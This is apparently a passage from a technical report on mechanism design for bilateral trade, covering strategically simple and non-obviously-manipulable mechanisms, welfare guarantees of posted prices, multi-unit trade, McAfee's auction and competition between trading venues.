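A small market with no agreed beliefs needs a different approach, such as what Börgers and Li call a strategically simple mechanism. In such a mechanism, traders can choose their best strategy using only their beliefs about the others' preferences and the certainty that the others won't choose a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse. They don't need to consider what the others believe about them. The double auction isn't strategically simple, because the seller's best price depends on the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer thinks the seller will ask.

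Börgers and Li prove that with one buyer and one seller, the strategically simple mechanisms are those in which one trader either refuses to trade or picks a price from a list fixed by the designer, and the other then accepts or rejects that price. The price cap discussed earlier is an example. The conflict with stability remains because the trader who proposes the price will sometimes ask too much.

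With uniform values between 0 and 1, these mechanisms can't improve on the best posted price. A seller with c = 0 who proposes price p expects to gain p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. By step 3 of the proof above, that seller's expected gain equals the overall probability of a sale. The average gain per sale is 1/2, because the buyer with v = 0 and the seller with c = 1 gain nothing. The expected gain from trade is therefore at most 1/8, which a posted price of 1/2 achieves.

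But a price cap is safer for a designer who doesn't know where to set the price. A posted price of 3/4 secures only 3/32, while any cap of at least 1/2 secures the full 1/8.

Another standard rules out only lies that are obviously beneficial to the trader. Archbold, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability for Single-Parameter Agents and Bilateral Trade*, take it from a 2020 paper by Troyan and Morrill. A lie is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better than the best possible outcome of honesty, or if its worst possible outcome is better than honesty's worst. A mechanism with no such lies is not obviously manipulable.

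By this standard, the conflict disappears in the example with the bicycle, tent and guitar if the traders may have any strict ranking of bundles. Under any stable mechanism, the worst that can happen to Ben if he is honest is that he keeps his guitar. Lying can't improve this worst case, because Ana might like her own endowment best, and Ben would then keep the guitar whatever he reported. In the best case, Ana's favourite bundle is exactly what is left after Ben takes his favourite, so honesty gets him that bundle. His lie about the tent still helps him when Ana has the ranking in the example, but it improves neither his worst case nor his best case.

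The same reasoning shows how weak the standard is. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) proves that in housing markets, an individually rational mechanism is never obviously manipulable if no two traders would both like to swap the houses it gives them. This holds even under many restrictions on preferences, such as when they depend on a house's position along a street. Doi and colleagues report that Demoor and colleagues independently proved a similar result for the case where traders can have any strict ranking of the houses.

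Doi and colleagues therefore extend the standard to groups. Suppose Ana and Ben each most want the other's house, but a mechanism sometimes has Ana swap with Cara instead. If Ana and Ben both claim that they would accept only each other's houses, the mechanism must let them swap no matter what Cara reports. Lying together guarantees them their first choices, while honesty doesn't, so the lie is obvious. Doi and colleagues prove that top trading cycles is the only individually rational mechanism that avoids obvious group lies and missed swaps between two traders.

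With one buyer and one seller, even the individual standard is too strong. Troyan and Morrill proved that every efficient and individually rational mechanism without a subsidy is obviously manipulable. To see why, suppose values are whole numbers of dollars from 0 to 12, and a sale happens when they are equal:

1. A buyer who reports 0 gets the good for nothing if c = 0. Honesty must offer an equally good best case, so every buyer must sometimes get the good for nothing.
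2. Without a subsidy, this is possible only when c = 0, because any other seller must be paid. A seller with c = 0 therefore always receives nothing.
3. But that seller could report 12 and receive at least 12 from a buyer with v = 12. This lie is an obvious manipulation.

Archbold and colleagues show that the problem remains even if a sponsor multiplies the buyer's payment by any fixed number, since the seller with c = 0 would still receive nothing. A sponsor who paid the shortfall in dollars could solve it, because VCG is DSIC and its deficit here is at most 12.

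They also show that no subsidy is needed if traders consider only the worst case. The rule that sets the price halfway between the reports passes this weaker test, since an honest trader's worst outcome is no gain and lying can't guarantee anything better. The rule fails the best-case test because a buyer with v = 10 pays at least 5 when honest, but could pay as little as 1 by reporting 2.

In December 2025, Arribillaga and Bonifacio found further negative results for dividing a single divisible good among people who each have an ideal amount. They consider rules that set a person's share using no information about that person's preferences except their ideal amount. With two people, any such rule that is efficient and not obviously manipulable must have a dictator. With any number of people, no such rule meeting these two conditions guarantees an equal share to everyone whose ideal is an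 equal share.

These results depend on the rules ignoring the rest of people's preferences. If preferences are continuous, a rule that uses them fully can choose an efficient allocation that both people like at least as much as an equal split. The argument about Ana and Ben then applies, so neither person has an obvious lie.

Arribillaga and Bonifacio instead keep the restriction on information and give up efficiency. They require only that everyone get their ideal amount when those amounts add up to the total. Suppose people start with endowments, and a rule meets this condition, is not obviously manipulable, and lets anyone whose endowment is ideal keep it. Such a rule lets a group trade only if its members' ideal amounts add up to what they already own. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cara each own 4 kilos and their ideal amounts are 6, 2 and 9, the rule can move 2 kilos from Ben to Ana while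 Cara keeps her 4. If Ben's ideal were 1 instead, nobody could trade, even if Ana and Ben would both still like to move the 2 kilos.

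## How much trade is lost if stability is given up?

A designer who insists on dominant strategies and a balanced budget has to leave some worthwhile trades undone. With one buyer and one seller, the designer can only post a price, so the loss depends on how much of the gains from trade a single price can achieve.

Suppose both values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the price is p. The seller accepts if c is below p and the buyer accepts if v is above p, so a sale happens with probability p(1 − p). When a sale happens, c averages p/2 and v averages (1 + p)/2, so the average gain is 1/2 whatever the price. The expected gain is therefore p(1 − p)/2. This is highest at p = 1/2, which gives the 1/8 mentioned earlier, or 75% of the maximum possible gain of 1/6. At this price, half of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but they would have produced an average gain of only 1/6 each.

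The same price achieves a larger share of the maximum if we measure welfare, meaning the value of the good to whoever ends up with it. Average welfare is 1/2 if the seller always keeps the good, 2/3 under efficient trade and 5/8 under the posted price, which is 94% of the maximum. The gains from trade are only the increase in welfare over leaving the good with the seller. A mechanism that secures some share of the gains therefore secures at least that share of welfare, but the reverse isn't true.

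### How much welfare can one price guarantee?

Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2018), in *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, show that a price equal to the seller's median value always secures at least half of the maximum welfare. Their proof considers each possible buyer value v separately:

- If v is above the median, a sale happens half the time and produces v. Efficient trade would produce v at most twice as often. When c is above v, the seller keeps the good, as efficiency requires. So welfare is at least half of the maximum.
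- If v is below the median, the buyer refuses. Efficient trade would produce a sale at most half the time, so it would add less than half the median. But half of all sellers value the good at the median or more, so leaving it with the seller is already worth at least half the median on average. Efficient trade therefore can't more than double welfare.

Setting the price at the buyer's median value doesn't work. Suppose the seller's value is always 1, while the buyer's is almost nothing slightly more than half the time and a million otherwise. The price is then almost nothing, so the seller always refuses to trade.

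A designer who knows only the seller's distribution can raise the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, by drawing the price at random from a suitable distribution. For any given buyer distribution, some single price does at least as well as the random one, so a designer who knows both distributions can always secure 63% with a single price.

If the buyer's and seller's values come from the same distribution, much less information is enough. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) shows that using a single value drawn from that distribution as the price guarantees 75% of maximum welfare. Using the mean guarantees (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%, and no posted price can guarantee more.

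*The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best possible guarantee for arbitrary distributions is 73.8024%. Theorists had previously narrowed it to between 72.92% and 73.805%. Tao Jiang, Minbo Gao and Shaowei Cai found the same number independently. In the hardest cases, the buyer's value is nearly always ordinary but in rare cases enormous, and the seller's values cover the ordinary range. A low price shuts out many sellers, who then keep the good even when the buyer's value is enormous, while a high price shuts out buyers with ordinary values.

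The same number is the limit for every DSIC mechanism that balances the budget exactly and never leaves a trader worse off, including randomized ones. A designer can exceed it by giving up the buyer's dominant strategy. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) guarantee 74.6% by letting the buyer propose a price at or above a minimum set by the designer.

### Why the gains from trade are harder to secure

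Blumrosen and Dobzinski also show that no posted price guarantees a fixed share of the gains from trade. To see why, suppose values are whole dollars from 0 to 12. The buyer's value is at least 1 with probability 1/2, at least 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving with each dollar. The seller's value follows the same pattern down from 12, so it is at most 11 with probability 1/2, at most 10 with probability 1/4, and so on.

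Worthwhile sales are rare in this market, and most would gain only a dollar or two, but they are spread evenly over the whole range of values. A posted price allows a sale only when it lies between the seller's and buyer's values. The best price, $6, captures about a third of the possible gains. If the range ran up to $100, no price would capture more than 4%.

Trade can add hardly any welfare, though. In the first version, the seller values the good at about 11 dollars on average, and the possible gains from trade are worth about a seventh of a cent. A mechanism that forbids trade altogether would therefore still achieve almost the maximum welfare.

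Lin and colleagues calculate that the best price secures at least 54% of the possible gains from trade when those gains equal the seller's average value, at least 36% when they are a tenth of that value, and at least 26% when they are a hundredth.

A fixed price also guarantees more of the gains from trade when both traders are likely to accept it. McAfee (2007) proves in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the share of the gains a price secures is at least the lower of the buyer's and the seller's probabilities of accepting it. So if the buyer's median valuation is above the seller's, any price between the two medians secures at least half the gains.

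*Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade* (2017) uses a price that the buyer and the seller are equally likely to accept. In every worthwhile sale, at least one of them would accept this price. So if a sale is worthwhile with probability r, each accepts with probability at least r/2, and trading at this price achieves at least a fraction r/2 of the possible gains.

Mechanisms that combine chance with money burning can do much better than a posted price, but Babaioff and colleagues show that for some distributions even these secure only a tiny share of the possible gains. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) shows that mechanisms can guarantee half of the possible gains when honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

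### Two units at a fixed price

With a single unit, a posted price at least completes every sale that both traders would accept at that price. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2018), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, show that this is impossible with several units. In their model, an outsider, such as a government, fixes the price, and the designer only has to find the best trade that both sides would accept.

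Suppose a seller has two concert tickets and the price is 5 each. One ticket is worth 9.80 to the seller, and a second adds only 0.10. The buyer wants to take a friend, so one ticket is worth 5 to the buyer and the pair is worth 10.10.

| Sale | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 0 | 4.90 |
| Both tickets | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose a DSIC mechanism, which may use chance, always secures at least a share α of the best acceptable gain.

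1. Selling one ticket gains 4.90 in total, and selling both gains only 0.20. The mechanism must therefore sell exactly one ticket with a probability of roughly α or more.
2. The buyer could report that the pair is worth 1,010. Selling both would then appear to gain about 1,000, so the mechanism would have to sell both with a probability of roughly α or more. The buyer really gains only from getting both tickets, so an honest report must lead to that outcome at least as often.
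3. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With these numbers, α can be at most about 0.52, and making the small gains still smaller brings the limit down to 1/2.

A mechanism that doesn't use chance can't guarantee any share at all, because it would have to make both sales with certainty.

With M units, the limit is 1/M. A crude mechanism achieves this limit by drawing a number of units at random and asking both traders whether they want to trade that many. The same limit applies to M different goods if the buyer wants only one of them.

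If both traders are known to value each extra unit less than the one before, the limit rises to 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is 2/3 for two units and about 0.34 for ten. With two units, the designer can reach this limit by offering a single unit with probability 2/3 and the pair with probability 1/3. The problem disappears if each trader values all units equally, because the best acceptable trade is then always all or nothing.

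A second unit also reduces the welfare guarantee when the designer can choose the price. Lin and colleagues found a case with two units in which each trader values the second unit less than the first and no price per unit achieves more than 72.91% of maximum welfare.

### Preset proportions for divisible goods

With divisible goods, the result is similar to a posted price. Jackson and Barbera proved that, under some further conditions, every DSIC exchange rule lets people trade only in a finite number of proportions chosen in advance. This number can grow with the number of traders.

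*Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange* (Tierney, 2021) describes these rules for two goods and traders who all start with the same amounts. A rule for n traders has at most n − 1 prices, and the number of people who want to buy determines which one applies. With three traders, the price might be 1 kilo of beans per kilo of rice if one person wants to buy rice at that price, and 2 kilos if two people want to buy at that price. If buyers and sellers want to trade different amounts, the rule rations the side that wants more.

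A buyer can't profit by bringing down the higher price, because the buyer would have to pose as a seller and could then only sell rice at the low price, not buy it.

Jackson and Barbera's result assumes individual rationality, equal treatment of traders regardless of name, non-bossiness and a technical condition on ties. Tierney reaches a similar class of rules with a weaker form of non-bossiness, but requires continuity and limits how much information traders must report.

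These rules remain inefficient however large the economy becomes. One reason is that the market-clearing price depends on how much people want to trade, while the rule's price depends only on how many want to buy. Suppose half of the traders want to buy rice at the rule's price, but each buyer wants a kilo and each seller offers only half a kilo. The buyers get half of what they want and would pay more for the rest. The proportion of unmet demand is the same with a million traders as with ten.

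Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, finds a similar structure in a different kind of problem, such as reassigning a hospital's cases among its doctors without using money. The mechanisms must be obviously strategy-proof, which roughly means that the worst result of following the intended strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Within a broad class of such mechanisms, the hospital can either give a doctor no choice or offer a short list of fixed directions for changing the current caseload.

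### Giving up the least valuable sale

When many people trade identical single units, the designer can do better than a posted price by sometimes cancelling one sale. McAfee published an auction of this kind in 1992:

1. Rank the buyers from the highest reported value down and the sellers from the lowest up, and pair them off for as long as the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.
2. Take the next buyer and seller in the rankings, who won't trade, and propose the midpoint of their values as the price.
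3. If this price is acceptable to everyone in the pairs, they all trade at it.
4. Otherwise, cancel the last pair's sale. The other buyers pay the value reported by that pair's buyer, and the other sellers receive the value reported by that pair's seller.

In an earlier example, the buyers' values were 10, 8 and 5 and the sellers' were 3, 4 and 7. The buyer and seller left out of the two pairs have values of 5 and 7, so the auction proposes a price of 6. Both pairs trade at this price and the budget balances, whereas VCG ran a deficit of 4.

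Now suppose the third seller's value is 12. The proposed price rises to 8.50, which is too high for the buyer at 8, so the auction cancels the sale between that buyer and the seller at 4. The buyer at 10 pays 8, the seller at 3 receives 4, and the auction keeps the other 4. The total gain falls from 11 to 7, and the traders get only 3 of it. The buyer at 8 could restore the cancelled sale by reporting 9, but would then pay 8.50.

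At most one sale is lost, and it is the least valuable of the efficient ones, so the loss per trader goes to zero as both sides of the market grow. The auction never runs a deficit, but Yoon points out that it doesn't balance the budget exactly. Yoon finds that, under some further conditions, a non-bossy mechanism that does balance the budget exactly must again use prices fixed in advance, which can vary only with the set of traders.

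The leftover money can go to a bystander if there is one. In another of Yoon's examples, one buyer pays a high posted price, the seller receives a low one, and a second buyer, who never trades, collects the difference. This balances the budget, but the gap between the prices prevents more sales than a single posted price would.

### What if people keep trading afterwards?

The incentive guarantees of all these mechanisms depend on trade ending when the mechanism does. But the traders may notice that gains remain. Suppose a mechanism offers Ana and Ben only the tent-for-guitar swap. Ben likes the tent more than his guitar, so accepting is his dominant strategy if trade ends there. If they can trade afterwards, he might refuse and try for the bicycle instead, because Ana would still rather give it up for the guitar than not trade at all. Similarly, a buyer with v = 10 might refuse a posted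 price of 7 in the hope that the seller will later accept 5.

Redesigning the mechanism can't solve this problem, because the mechanism and the trading that follows it form one larger procedure, and the revelation principle applies to that procedure too. If the later trading always completes every worthwhile exchange, the whole procedure is stable, so it can't give everyone a dominant strategy in any domain where stability and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility conflict. Honesty remains a dominant strategy only if the outcome is final, for instance because the traders can't find each other outside the mechanism.

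Later trading also takes time. McAfee cites a 1993 paper by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere in which a buyer and a seller who can keep bargaining eventually trade whenever it is worthwhile. But the delay reduces their gains, so their total gains stay within Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit.

### Leaving before trade begins

Traders can also leave for another venue before the mechanism starts. Peivandi and Vohra (2017), in *Instability of Centralized Markets*, call a mechanism stable if no group of traders would rather use a different one. Traders make this choice knowing only their own values and the likely values of others. Earlier in this report, "stable" described an allocation that leaves no worthwhile trade undone.

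In their model, a rival venue invites a group of traders. The group trades there if everyone accepts and stays if anyone declines. A trader's willingness to leave therefore reveals something about that trader's value, and the others take this into account.

Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the existing market posts a price of 0.7. A rival offers to charge the buyer 0.51, pay the seller 0.49 and keep the difference. Buyers with v above 0.51 would move. A seller with c = 0 knows that a buyer willing to move has a value above 0.51, and that only 61% of such buyers would pay 0.7. Staying is therefore worth 0.43 to this seller on average, while moving is worth 0.49, so the seller moves, as does every seller with c below about 0.16.

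Such rivals can't draw traders away from a price of 1/2. To attract even the seller with c = 0, a cheaper rival would have to offer an expected payment of at least 1/4. If it charges the buyer x, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − x. The rival pays the seller less than x, so the seller's expected payment is below x(1 − x), which is never above 1/4. A more expensive rival fails to attract buyers for the same reason. A posted price of 1/2 is therefore stable in Peivandi and Vohra's sense, although it prevents a beneficial trade when v = 0.9 and c = 0.6.

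The immune price depends on the distribution of values. Peivandi and Vohra prove that no deterministic DSIC mechanism that never runs a deficit can be immune under every distribution if its rules don't depend on the distribution. The proof relies on the conflict between DSIC and efficiency. If everyone is almost certain what the values are, a rival mechanism can offer the people who should trade nearly the whole gain from trade. To keep them, the existing mechanism must already give them all of it. Immunity under every distribution would therefore require efficient trade for every combination of values, which such a mechanism can't achieve.

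More efficient mechanisms aren't necessarily safer from rivals. In the haggling equilibrium that achieves 84% of the gains for uniform values, no sale takes place when v − c is below 1/4. Peivandi and Vohra construct a rival that completes each sale with a probability of only 7/12 but still attracts buyers with values from 17/32 to 21/32 and sellers with values from 11/32 to 15/32, many of whom would otherwise miss a worthwhile sale.

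Peivandi and Vohra offer their theorem as an explanation of why trade in shares and online advertising is spread over many venues. The theorem shows that a profitable rival can exist under some distribution of values, but it doesn't show that real markets split for this reason. They also note that the rival's profit shrinks towards zero as the number of traders grows, which weakens the explanation for the largest exchanges.

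Data on Canadian government bonds suggest other motives. Wittwer and Allen estimate in *Centralizing Over-the-Counter Markets?* that many investors wouldn't use a central platform even if they could, because it is costly, competition for their business is low, and they value their relationships with dealers.

Malamud and Rostek (2017) show in *Decentralized Exchange* that splitting a market into several exchanges can raise welfare, even though it always increases the effect of each person's trades on prices. Several exchanges can share risk more efficiently than a single one among traders who differ in how much they dislike it.
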